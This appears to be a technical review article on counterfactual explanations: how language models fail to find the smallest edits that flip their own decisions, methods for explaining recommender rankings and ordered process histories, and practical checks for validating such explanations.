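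With the request, most edits are too small to change the decision. The valid ones look very precise partly because of a selection effect. A model that always made one small edit would flip only decisions that were already next to the boundary, where a small edit is about the right size. Across the three tasks, the models found an exact nearest flip in about 15 percent of cases, slightly more than half of their valid edits.

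A language model's explanation of its own decision can mislead people in two ways. Suppose a model predicts high risk for a patient with a blood pressure of 135, and its explanation is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If 130 would have been enough, the explanation is true but makes the required change seem larger than it is. If the model still predicts high risk at 110, the explanation is false, and someone would have to run the model on the changed input to find out.

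The trade-off persisted with three other distance measures, twenty rewordings of each prompt and more random sampling. The test of distance measures supposedly used house prices, but its baseline figures are identical to Llama's income results. The main limitation is that the tested inputs had only four features, far fewer than real inputs have. The researchers expect models to do even worse with more features, which is plausible but untested.

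### Why the edits miss

One possible cause is that the model has no stable boundary to find. The researchers checked this by asking Llama the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

Difficulty with the distance formula may also explain some of the failures of Gemma, Llama, Claude and GPT-4.1. When asked which of four alternatives was closest to a given house, they were right 58 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The two DeepSeek models and o3 were right 98 to 100 percent of the time, yet only 32 to 50 percent of o3's smallest-change edits and 10 to 34 percent of DeepSeek's were valid.

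That leaves self-prediction, the ability to tell how one would answer a question without being asked it. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces in which the larger DeepSeek model edited descriptions of houses. The model compared distances competently but never considered what its own answer to the edited description would be. Instead, it reasoned about house prices in general, or about the decision boundary of some other model it couldn't inspect.

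They then gave the model a six-step plan that included proposing at least five edits, predicting its own answer to each and choosing the smallest that would work. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the original house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model calculates that removing 500 square feet is the smallest change. (It doesn't average over the four features, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) It then predicts that the house would fall below $1.5 million, and its only reason is that area matters to price.

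This is decent evidence that poor self-prediction is the main obstacle, though the test with the six-step plan covers only one model and one task. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in other conversations. An easy way around the problem is to run each proposed edit and tell the model the result, so that it doesn't have to predict anything. iFlip does this when the classifier is a separate program.

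### Larger models and more natural text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether larger models give better explanations. They ran ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Every prompt asked for minimal changes. The *plain* prompt gave the model its earlier label and asked for an edit. The *chat-history* prompt kept the decision and the edit in one conversation. The *rationale-guided* prompt had the model list the words responsible for its decision and then change only those. The table shows flip rates for seven of the ten models.

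| Model | Reviews: plain | Reviews: chat-history | Reviews: rationale-guided | Pairs: plain | Pairs: chat-history | Pairs: rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
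| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 92.0% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds 11.9 percentage points to the flip rate, after allowing for the task, prompt and model family. This is an average, and most of the gain comes from the smaller models, some of which can barely do the task. Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters didn't raise Qwen's average flip rate on either task, so the estimate shouldn't be extended to larger models.

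They also measured whether the edits changed the words that people consider important. Human annotators had marked the evidence for the correct label in each text, and the score is the share of edits that fall on those words. The rationale-guided prompt got the highest score in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It also kept the text closest to the original in 15 combinations, but it flipped fewer decisions than the chat-history prompt in 13. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it makes explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

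The rationale-guided prompt flipped more decisions than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, so this comparison is less clear. It did worse on both tasks for all three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, but not for the largest Llama. It is safer to conclude that agreement with the evidence people mark can't replace testing the model on the edited text. For example, a model might classify a review by the score at the end while people mark the adjectives. An edit to the adjectives would then look convincing but leave the model's decision unchanged.

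Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also had models name the important words first, with equally mixed results. This reduced the largest Llama's valid edits from 90 to 47 percent on decisions about people. It appears to raise Mistral 24B's from 0 to 74 percent on maths problems, but that model's figures with and without the earlier conversation look swapped. Without that conversation, none of the other six models got above 10 percent with this prompt.

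A model can also write the counterfactual first and use it to help name the important words. Tan and colleagues had models write a counterfactual, confirm that it changed their classification and then study both versions of the review. They judged the chosen words with the same masking test. Editing five words per IMDb review flipped Llama 3 70B's classification in 80 percent of cases when the model had revised its choice after seeing the counterfactual, compared with 72 percent when it hadn't seen one. GPT-4o gained only one or two percentage points. With 100 reviews per data set, even the larger difference is only suggestive.

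### Do abler models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest determinant of quality, while *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. These findings are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close the edit is to the original text, whereas the second paper uses excess distance, which measures how far the edit is from the nearest edit that flips the model's decision.

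The largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews had a closeness of 0.78 with the plain prompt, so roughly a fifth of the text changed. Closeness doesn't measure whether that much change was necessary. It would be the same even if changing one word would have been enough, in which case the edits were far too large. Kalyvas and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the smallest edits, since no one can query every possible review.

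The paper's sample conversation shows the difficulty. The review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The rewrite replaces all three criticisms with praise, and the classification changes. Undoing the changes one at a time, as with iFlip's edits, would show how many were necessary.

The type of input probably matters as well. A house can lose 500 square feet and remain much the same, so a model that edits cautiously can easily change too little. Film reviews allow few such partial changes, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the meaning at once. This would explain why minimal edits often work for reviews but usually fail for houses. The studies also tested different ranges of models. All seven models in the study of small tasks had at least 27 billion parameters or were leading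 commercial systems, so that study leaves out the sizes at which Kalyvas and colleagues saw most of their gains.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues seem to contradict both by writing that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their own results don't support this. With the plain prompt, the larger Llama does better than the smaller one on all six data sets, for instance by 94 to 42 percent on film reviews. Gemma and Mistral show no consistent pattern. So larger models are generally better at writing an edit that flips their decision, at least up to a point, but there is no good evidence that they are better at finding the smallest such edit.

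### Newer models

These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Kalyvas and colleagues published theirs in September 2026, but they used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which were already old by then. For newer models, the closest evidence is about self-prediction, which a model needs to find a small edit that would change its decision without trying the edit out.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine tasks, such as predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, the edit added a short false statement to a maths problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved the original problem correctly, answering 623. Both predicted that the addition wouldn't change their answer, but with it GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly predicted that a request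 for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" wouldn't lead it to write explicit loops. The share of its programs with such loops rose from two in five to five in five.

Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case, because such a rule can often be right. If edits change a model's answer only 5 percent of the time, for example, always predicting "no change" is right 95 percent of the time. A score of 0 therefore means no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best overall result was 0.147, from DeepSeek-V3.1. One of the nine tasks is to write an edit that flips the model's own answer, but the overall score averages that task with the other eight, so it doesn't measure how well these models write counterfactuals.

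Training improves self-prediction, apparently without giving models special insight into themselves. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did, although another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new cases, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw the same conversation. When they trained Qwen and Llama models on identical data about each other, the outsider predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The question isn't settled, though, because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ordinary prose explanations predict their behaviour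 better than explanations written by other models.

Someone who can run the edits doesn't need to rely on the model's ability to predict itself. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one model investigates another by making 5 to 15 edits to a prompt and sampling the responses to each. In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the range of "randomNum(10, 2)" as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

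## Explaining decisions based on a history of actions

A change to a history of purchases or films watched is harder to check than an edit to a film review, which takes one run of the classifier. The output is often a ranking, and the model may have been trained on the same actions that the explanation removes. Some histories also have an order, so removing one event can leave a record that no real customer or patient could have produced.

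### Asking about a ranking

Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, give the example of a user to whom a service recommends *The Godfather Part II*. Without *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather* in the user's history, the service would have recommended *Apt Pupil*. In general, if *r* is the recommended item and *A* is the user's list of actions, the explanation is a set *E* whose removal puts some other item *j* ahead:

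$$s_j(A \setminus E) > s_r(A \setminus E)$$

A user may also ask why an item is in the top five. Removing past actions pushes the item out only if at least five others then rank above it, so having one other item overtake it is often not enough.

A classifier's threshold stays fixed while the search removes features. In a ranking, the recommended item's score is compared with a competing item's score instead, and removals change both. If the crime films in Sam's history support the first and second recommendations equally, removing them lowers both scores and leaves the order unchanged.

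Removing an item from a user's history can also lead the recommender to suggest that same item, because recommenders normally leave out what the user has already seen. This can produce useless explanations such as "If you hadn't watched *The Godfather*, we would have recommended *The Godfather*." Five removed films could even push an item out of the top five by taking all five places. Tran and colleagues avoid this by choosing the replacement from the original top recommendations. For the top-five question, it is safest to bar removed items from the new ranking.

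The phrase "if you hadn't watched it" could also mean either that the film is removed from the model's input or that the model is retrained without it. The first is quicker to test, and SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C do this by deleting the film from the input and keeping everything the model has learned. That works for a recommender that computes its scores from the user's current list of films. Other recommenders store a vector of numbers for each user, fitted to that person's past ratings. Deleting a film from the record doesn't change the stored vector, so the recommendation changes only after the model is retrained. Retraining for every candidate set of films would take far too long, so methods that use the second meaning have to estimate the result. The two tests can give different results, so an explanation should make clear which test it refers to.

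### An exact answer for one kind of recommender

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) computes exact minimum-size explanations for recommenders based on PageRank. These recommenders use a network that links users to the items they rated or reviewed, and items to their categories. An imaginary surfer starts at Sam. At each step, the surfer has a 15 percent chance of jumping back to Sam and otherwise follows a random link. The service recommends the item the surfer lands on most often among those Sam hasn't already acted on.

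Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that after removing a set of actions *E*, the score of an item *r* is

$$s_r(A \setminus E) = c(E) \sum_{a \in A \setminus E} w_a \, p_a(r)$$

Here *w<sub>a</sub>* is the weight of the link that action *a* created, and *p<sub>a</sub>(r)* is the score of *r* for a surfer who starts at the other end of that link, in a network without any of Sam's actions. The factor *c(E)* depends on which actions are removed but is the same for every item, so it can't affect the order. Item *r* therefore stays ahead of *j* as long as the sum of *w<sub>a</sub>*(*p<sub>a</sub>(r)* − *p<sub>a</sub>(j)*) over the remaining actions is positive. Each action contributes a fixed amount to this sum, so removing the largest contributions first gives the smallest set, as in a linear classifier. In the paper's small example, two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022. Removing the first leaves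 a negative sum, so the rival takes the lead. PRINCE repeats this for every permitted replacement and returns the smallest set.

On networks built from Amazon and Goodreads reviews, the explanations contained an average of 3.4 and 1.7 actions, respectively, when the replacement had to come from the original top five recommendations. Choosing actions only by their contribution to the recommended item required removing 4.6 and 2.2. The number of permitted replacements had an even larger effect. On Amazon data, the average fell from 5.1 actions with the top three to 1.8 with the top 20, because a longer list is more likely to contain an item that can move into first place after only a few removals. But that item may be a strange alternative. For example, if one user had not given a nursery storage unit a high rating, the system would have recommended a Google Chromecast instead of a baby stroller.

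The proof covers only links that lead out from the user. Ratings and reviews in these networks create links in both directions, so removing the user's link to an item apparently leaves the item's link back to the user in place, although neither would exist if the user had never rated the item. The guarantee also depends on the PageRank formula, which has no equivalent in most neural recommenders.

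### Estimating a model trained without some actions

Tran and colleagues extended the idea to neural recommenders with a method called ACCENT. It relies on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point were missing. Training chooses parameters θ that minimise the average loss *L* over *n* recorded interactions. Removing one interaction *z* reduces its weight from 1/*n* to zero, which shifts the parameters by approximately

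$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss on *z* responds to each parameter. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it shows how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. A neural recommender has too many parameters for the full calculation, so ACCENT uses an earlier shortcut that updates only the numbers representing the user and the item. The search then has four steps:

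1. Take another item from the original top recommendations and calculate how far the recommended item leads it.
2. Estimate how much each of the user's actions contributes to that lead, by subtracting its influence on the rival's score from its influence on the recommended item's score.
3. Remove actions in order of their contribution until the estimated lead is gone, and give up on this rival if no positive contributions remain.
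4. Repeat for the other candidates and return the smallest set.

An invented example shows why the second step subtracts. The recommended film has a score of 0.90 and the rival 0.80.

| Film in the history | Influence on the recommended film | Influence on the rival | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Film 1 contributes most to the recommended film's score but adds almost as much to the rival's. ACCENT removes films 2 and 3, which brings the recommended film's score to 0.80 and the rival's to 0.82. A search that ranked films only by their influence on the recommended film would remove film 1 first and would have to remove all three.

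Tran and colleagues tested ACCENT on 452 MovieLens users with two neural recommenders, NCF and RCF. For every explanation, they retrained the model without the removed ratings and checked whether the predicted replacement became the top recommendation. The table gives results for replacements chosen from the top five recommendations. The two comparison methods rank actions by their influence on the recommended item or by attention weights (numbers inside RCF that control how much each past item counts). Both skip actions whose removal doesn't narrow the score gap between the recommended item and its replacement.

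| Recommender | Method | Confirmed by retraining | Average actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | ACCENT | 57.3% | 4.7 |
| | Influence on the recommended item | 56.0% | 8.0 |
| RCF | ACCENT | 81.9% | 2.8 |
| | Influence on the recommended item | 81.6% | 4.2 |
| | Attention weights | 77.0% | 3.6 |

ACCENT's explanations are shorter than those from plain influence, but they are not more often true. With NCF, more than two in five were false. For that model, the typical error in the estimated influence of a set was 0.36, slightly more than the standard deviation of the true influences, 0.34. ACCENT also adds up the influences of single actions as if they were independent, and when that overestimates their joint effect, the search stops too early. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, a follow-up from 2022, also warns that ACCENT's greedy search may find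 smaller sets but make more errors.

Tran and colleagues suggest retraining the model once the search stops and resuming the search if the recommendation hasn't changed. This check should also include retraining once on the complete data, because a neural network may rank items with close scores differently after retraining even if no actions were removed.

### Popular items in the explanation

Different sets of past actions can often explain the same recommendation. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (Hasami and Mansoury, 2025) argues that the explanation method ACCENT tends to choose actions involving popular items. These items appear in more of the training data and so shape the model more, which gives them high influence scores. Someone who mostly watches obscure films may then get an explanation that cites only the one blockbuster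 in their history.

Hasami and Mansoury measured the mismatch by comparing the popularity of the items in explanations with that of the items in users' histories. They did this for 250 users with unusually obscure tastes and 250 with unusually mainstream tastes in each of two data sets, MovieLens and Amazon video games. They also tried a remedy in which a language model writes a short profile of the user's taste and a program finds the item whose absence would change that profile most. The program removes five such items from each MovieLens history, or one from each Amazon history, before ACCENT starts its search.

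| Users | Mismatch with ACCENT | Mismatch after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, obscure tastes | 8.58 | 5.24 |
| MovieLens, mainstream tastes | 21.58 | 16.25 |
| Amazon, obscure tastes | 3.83 | 9.13 |
| Amazon, mainstream tastes | 14.29 | 6.06 |

The figures are distances between two popularity distributions, and lower is better. Most of the differences are not statistically significant. Performance clearly deteriorates in the third row, although Hasami and Mansoury write that the filter never harms it. The share of MovieLens users for whom ACCENT found no explanation also rose from 14.6 to 21.2 percent.

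The evidence for the bias itself is weak. The second measure is the squared difference between the average popularity of the items in a user's explanation and that of the items in the user's history. A randomly drawn explanation of one or two items would also score above zero, and the study doesn't compare its results with random explanations. On MovieLens, the filter moved explanations for mainstream viewers towards *more* popular films, which doesn't fit a simple tendency to favour popular ones.

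Hiding these items may also be a mistake. Suppose someone with obscure tastes watches a superhero film with friends and then gets recommendations for similar films. That film is probably the reason, and it is what the user most needs to hear about, but a filter that removes untypical items might hide it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' approach is less strict. It gives some features higher costs, but a high-cost feature can still appear in an explanation when nothing else changes the decision.

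### Comparing eleven methods

Most of these methods had been tested only by their inventors, who used different data and different measures. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran eleven of them on six recommenders and three data sets, which covered Amazon fashion products (about 5 items per history on average), MovieLens (about 95) and Yahoo music (about 27). They deleted actions from each recommender's input but kept its parameters fixed, so their results don't show what a retrained model would do.

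Some methods only give each past action an importance score. To test these, Nguyen and colleagues removed a tenth of the history at a time, most important actions first, and recorded how long the recommended item stayed in the top *K*. For methods that return a set of changes, they measured how often those changes pushed the item out of the top *K* and how many changes there were. They ran both tests for single items and for the whole list at once.

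The next table covers matrix factorisation, a recommender that represents users and items as short vectors. Each cell gives the share of top-five items pushed out and the average number of actions removed. LXR trains a separate network to score past actions, and the benchmark removes every action scored above 0.5.

| Method | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 26%, 0.5 | 11%, 9.0 | 19%, 4.5 |
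| ACCENT | 19%, 0.5 | 15%, 1.0 | 23%, 0.9 |
| LXR | 70%, 1.9 | 76%, 10.8 | 65%, 2.5 |

PRINCE and ACCENT do very badly on the top-five question. PRINCE's guarantee covers only PageRank, and ACCENT only tries to get one rival ranked above the recommended item, which can leave that item second and still in the top five. The averages and their spread imply that ACCENT removed exactly one action in 99.8 percent of the MovieLens cases, and none in more than half of the Amazon cases. These results are a good reason not to use either method unchanged for the top-five question, but they are weak evidence of how well each method does what it was designed to do.

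LXR was originally reported to rank past actions better than its competitors, and the benchmark mostly confirmed this for matrix factorisation. But for DiffRec, a newer recommender that works by removing noise from a user's data, a version of LIME adapted to recommendations did best by a wide margin. LXR's fixed cutoff also does nothing to keep its sets of actions small. Putting actions back one at a time, as with SEDC, would probably shorten its explanations.

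Five of the methods came from research on classifying the nodes of a network, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted them to recommenders that use the whole network of users and items. The table shows the same two figures for LightGCN, one of these recommenders, and includes GREASE, which was designed for recommendations.

| Method | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREASE | 84%, 9 | 12%, 34 | 20%, 25 |
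| CF-GNNExplainer | 31%, 0.8 | 22%, 2 | out of memory |
| CF² | 42%, 25 | 54%, 66,373 | 48%, 18,522 |
| CLEAR | 69%, 9 | out of memory | out of memory |
| UNR-Explainer | 48%, 2 | 13%, 1 | 21%, 2 |
| C2Explainer | 52%, 111 | 93%, 221,161 | out of memory |

C2Explainer has the highest success rate on MovieLens, but its average explanation consists of 221,161 added or removed links in a data set with 575,128 interactions. Nearly all of these links belong to other people. No user could read or act on such an explanation, and showing it would reveal what others had watched. Ghazimatin and colleagues limited PRINCE to the user's own actions for these reasons. GREASE does very well on the small Amazon data set but poorly on the two larger ones, so a test on small data alone would have been misleading. On Yahoo data, CF² took almost 16 minutes per explanation and GREASE almost six, while LXR took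 0.002 seconds once its network was trained.

Either the adapted LIME or LXR with a pruning step is a sensible first choice for a recommender that reads the user's own list. Methods outside the benchmark may do better. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) describes a method that aims to find the closest realistic change for most recommenders without an exhaustive search.

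### When the order matters

So far, a history has been a set of actions, but in a hospital's records the order matters too. Suppose a patient gives consent at 9:00, goes through triage at 9:10 and receives treatment at 10:00, and a model predicts a long stay. Deleting "consent" leaves a record of a patient who entered triage without consent, which the hospital doesn't allow. Moving "consent" to the end keeps all three events but breaks the same rule. Deleting "treatment" leaves an ordinary record of a patient who is still waiting to be treated.

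The model may well predict "short stay" for one of the impossible records. This prediction is hard to interpret, like a prediction for the broken text that deleting words can leave, and the hospital can't learn from it what could have gone differently.

Even a permitted deletion changes more than one thing. Without triage, the treatment moves from third place to second, which changes both inputs in a model with a separate input for each position. The intervals of 10 and 50 minutes also become one 60-minute interval. Moving the treatment to 9:10 would close the gap but shorten the visit, and the prediction might change for that reason alone. An explanation of a timed record should therefore state what happened to the later events and their times.

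### Editing a sequence

A search over ordered histories can replace or move events as well as delete them, so there are many more possible edits. A genetic algorithm is a common way to search them. It starts with many edited histories and keeps those that come closest to changing the model's output with few edits. It then combines parts of these histories, adds random changes and repeats the process. Each candidate history requires another query to the model, which can be a problem for anyone outside the company that runs it.

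In *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain recommendations based on sessions, which are short visits by anonymous users. They look for a set of items in the session whose removal pushes the recommended item out of the top *K*, and which is enough on its own to keep it there. The whole session would usually meet both conditions, so the set should also be as small as possible. They show that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard.

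The program goes through the session from the first item to the last and decides whether to include each one. It learns from a reward that adds points for passing each test, for a short explanation and for keeping the recommended item high in the ranking. Both tests give the model a session in which the gaps left by missing items are closed up, so they don't separate the effect of an item from the effect of the new order.

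The table gives results on MovieLens for five recommenders. The first figure in each cell is the score for necessity (the removal test) and the second is the score for sufficiency (the test of the set on its own). CR-VAE is an earlier method that Zhou and colleagues reimplemented.

| Recommender | Random items | CR-VAE | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC | 61%, 27% | 76%, 42% | 99.6%, 92% |
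| BERT4REC | 71%, 6% | 90%, 36% | 99.7%, 80% |
| NARM | 83%, 1% | 74%, 25% | 99.6%, 13% |
| SR-GNN | 60%, 4% | 79%, 59% | 89%, 29% |
| GCSAN | 59%, 4% | 72%, 38% | 97%, 32% |

Necessity is easy to achieve here, since even random items score between 59 and 83 percent. On a combined score, the new method beat CR-VAE in 10 of 15 combinations of recommender and data set. Its sufficiency for SR-GNN is uncertain because the paper gives 29 percent in one table and 53 percent in another, but even at 53 percent the new method would be just behind CR-VAE on the combined score.

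The explanations are also long for such short histories. With SR-GNN, they averaged 2.9 items for baby products and 4.6 for films, while training sessions averaged 5.7 and 9.5 items. A user learns little from an explanation that includes half of the visit.

### Making the edits obey rules

In *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025) let the user state rules, such as that consent must come before triage, and restrict the search to sequences that obey them. Neither a plain genetic search nor Zhou and colleagues' program accounts for such rules. Their method works on process traces, which list the steps in a case such as a loan application or insurance claim.

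Their example is an estate agency whose model predicts that a rental negotiation will fail. The agency always runs an automatic check and never does a manual check before it. It also sticks to one way of contacting each applicant. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order, the first rule is

$$(\neg\,\text{manual check}) \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{automatic check}$$

where U means "until". Of five proposed counterfactuals, one reverses the two checks and two mix phone calls with text messages or emails, so only two are possible.

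A program can turn such a rule into a small automaton that reads the trace step by step. For the rule about checks, the automaton starts in a waiting state. An automatic check moves it to a satisfied state, where anything may follow, while a manual check before then moves it permanently to a failed state. Buliga and colleagues build this into a genetic search in two ways. The stricter version never changes or introduces a step that a rule mentions. The more flexible version may replace a step with any other that takes the automaton to the same next state. Buliga and colleagues prove that, with either version, every edited trace obeys the rules if the original did.

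The drawback is that some legitimate edits become unreachable. The rules would have allowed the agency to send text messages throughout instead of phoning, but replacing only the first call would change the automaton's state, and neither version can replace both calls together. Both versions also keep the trace at its original length, so they can't skip or add a step, although two of the five counterfactuals in the example do.

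Buliga and colleagues explained predictions for insurance claims and two sets of loan applications. The table shows results when half of the kinds of step appeared in the rules. Each cell gives the average share of positions changed and the running time in seconds.

| Method | Claims | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic search | 41%, 3 | 55%, 535 | 60%, 288 |
| Retry until the rules hold | 27%, 10 | 20%, 1,500 | 17%, 566 |
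| Stricter version | 22%, 5 | 24%, 451 | 9%, 261 |
| Flexible version | 27%, 5 | 30%, 780 | 18%, 463 |

Some of this closeness comes from the restriction itself, because a search that can't change half of the kinds of step can't move far from the original. The resulting counterfactuals are also less varied. When the rules mentioned only a tenth of the kinds of step, the differences were smaller, and on the claims data all four methods stayed equally close to the original. Buliga and colleagues report that every run produced the requested number of counterfactuals, but they don't separately report how often these changed the model's prediction, so a user should still run each one through the model.

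The ordinary search obeyed the rules in 80 to 99 percent of cases on average, depending on how much the rules covered. This suggests that an ordinary search, followed by discarding the traces that break a rule, could be an alternative that takes less computation. The figure should be read with caution, however, because the published formula for scoring candidates adds a point when a trace obeys the rules, just as it adds penalties for distance and failure, so obeying the rules would count against the trace. If the code does the same, a corrected search might obey the rules more often.

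### When either event would have been enough

*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) uses a medical example to show a weakness of the but-for test, under which an event is a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. A patient arrives after a road accident with a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have been fatal. Removing just one injury would not have prevented the death, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

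The same thing happens with a model that predicts death from either injury, and it is why SEDC has no guidance when a model responds to either of two films. A search over sets can still find the answer, {head injury, ruptured aorta}. Yaacov and colleagues object that a counterfactual naming both injuries might suggest that they were fatal only in combination. But if the set is irreducible, putting either injury back restores the prediction of death, so each was enough given the rest of the record. If the model had predicted death only when both were present, there would have been two explanations, each naming one injury. The objection is to the wording, and adding "either one would have been enough" answers it.

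A harder case is a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. If the reaction had not come first, the transfusion would have killed the patient by raising the level of potassium in the blood. The reaction therefore fails the but-for test, although it killed the patient. In Halpern and Pearl's theory of *actual causality*, the test can hold other facts fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that the potassium did not kill the patient and remove the reaction, the patient survives, so the reaction counts as a cause. An event's *responsibility* is 1 divided by the number of events one has to change or hold fixed, for the smallest cause that includes it. Each of the two injuries in the accident has a responsibility of one half.

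Yaacov and colleagues built a tool, AC4PM, that estimates responsibility for predictions about process traces. It avoids impossible sequences by comparing whole traces instead of editing one:

1. Collect the traces in the training data and add 100 from a simulator, a neural network trained to continue traces of this process.
2. Find the traces for which the model gives a different prediction.
3. For each of these, find the shortest opening part after which every collected trace with the same opening gets that prediction, and list the events in it that differ from the original.
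4. Discard any list that contains a shorter list that also works, and give events on the shortest remaining lists the highest responsibility.

AC4PM estimates what the model would have predicted if the case had gone differently and later events had changed as a result, whereas deleting triage shows how the model responds to an edited record.

But AC4PM never holds other events fixed, because doing so could produce a trace that the process can't generate. Identifying the allergic reaction as the cause requires holding events fixed, so the tool can't reproduce the reasoning in its inventors' example. It can handle the two injuries if the collected traces include similar patients with neither injury.

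Yaacov and colleagues compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP on 22 data sets, using two classifiers. With the neural network classifier, AC4PM gave the most consistent explanations over repeated runs on 13 data sets, while SHAP ran out of memory on 12. AC4PM was slow on long traces, taking up to nine and a half minutes per explanation, compared with half a minute for LIME. Its explanations were shorter than LIME's on all but one data set, but SHAP's were shorter than AC4PM's on 4 of the 10 data sets that SHAP completed.

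None of these tests checks whether AC4PM finds the right causes, since nobody knows the true causes in real hospital or loan records. The length of an explanation is a weak substitute for that check. Yaacov and colleagues count a set of events as sufficient if every case in the data that shares those events gets the same prediction. In one data set, 576 of the 577 cases follow different sequences, and AC4PM's explanations cover only 6 percent of the events. With so little overlap between cases, a few events may count as sufficient simply because hardly any other case shares them.

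## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation, whichever method produced it. The first of the five checks below takes the least work. Nearly all the research on the other four concerns tabular data (records with a fixed set of fields, such as loan applications), and its findings don't always hold for texts or lists of actions.

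### Running the change and its parts

You can check a counterfactual explanation by running both the original input and the changed one with the model and threshold that produced the decision. A language model needs a fresh context for this. The explanation fails if both inputs get the same decision, which happens even with published methods. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested a method called ROAR-LIME on wine-quality data. It proposed a change for every wine they asked about, but 27 percent of the proposals didn't change the decision. ROAR-LIME searches a linear approximation of the model, and a change that flips the approximation's decision may not flip the model's.

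The next step is to test every smaller part of the change. If one of them is enough, the rest is unnecessary and should be removed. A set of *k* changes has 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 2 smaller parts, so testing them all takes 6 runs for three films, 1,022 for ten, and 32,766 for the 15 words that Martens and Provost needed for an average adult page. For sets that large, the practical substitute is to put features back one at a time, as with SEDC.

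A change in an amount can also be partly undone. If an explanation raises an applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000, the check should test whether £40,000 also changes the model's decision. For a rewritten text, the check should exclude any combination of undone edits that leaves an unreadable sentence.

### Comparing the changed input with real cases

A model gives an answer for any input, but its answer for an input unlike anything in its training data may be an accident of training. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) used SEDC to explain why a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow in a set of census records earned less than $50,000. The counterfactual was a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married and whose family role was "wife". Each value is ordinary on its own, but no real person has all of them.

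A stricter test comes from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual *x′* *justified* if a chain of small steps connects it to a real training case *a* that the model correctly places in the new class, and the prediction never changes along the way:

$$x' = e_0, e_1, \dots, e_N = a \quad \text{with} \quad d(e_i, e_{i+1}) < \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(e_i) = f(x')$$

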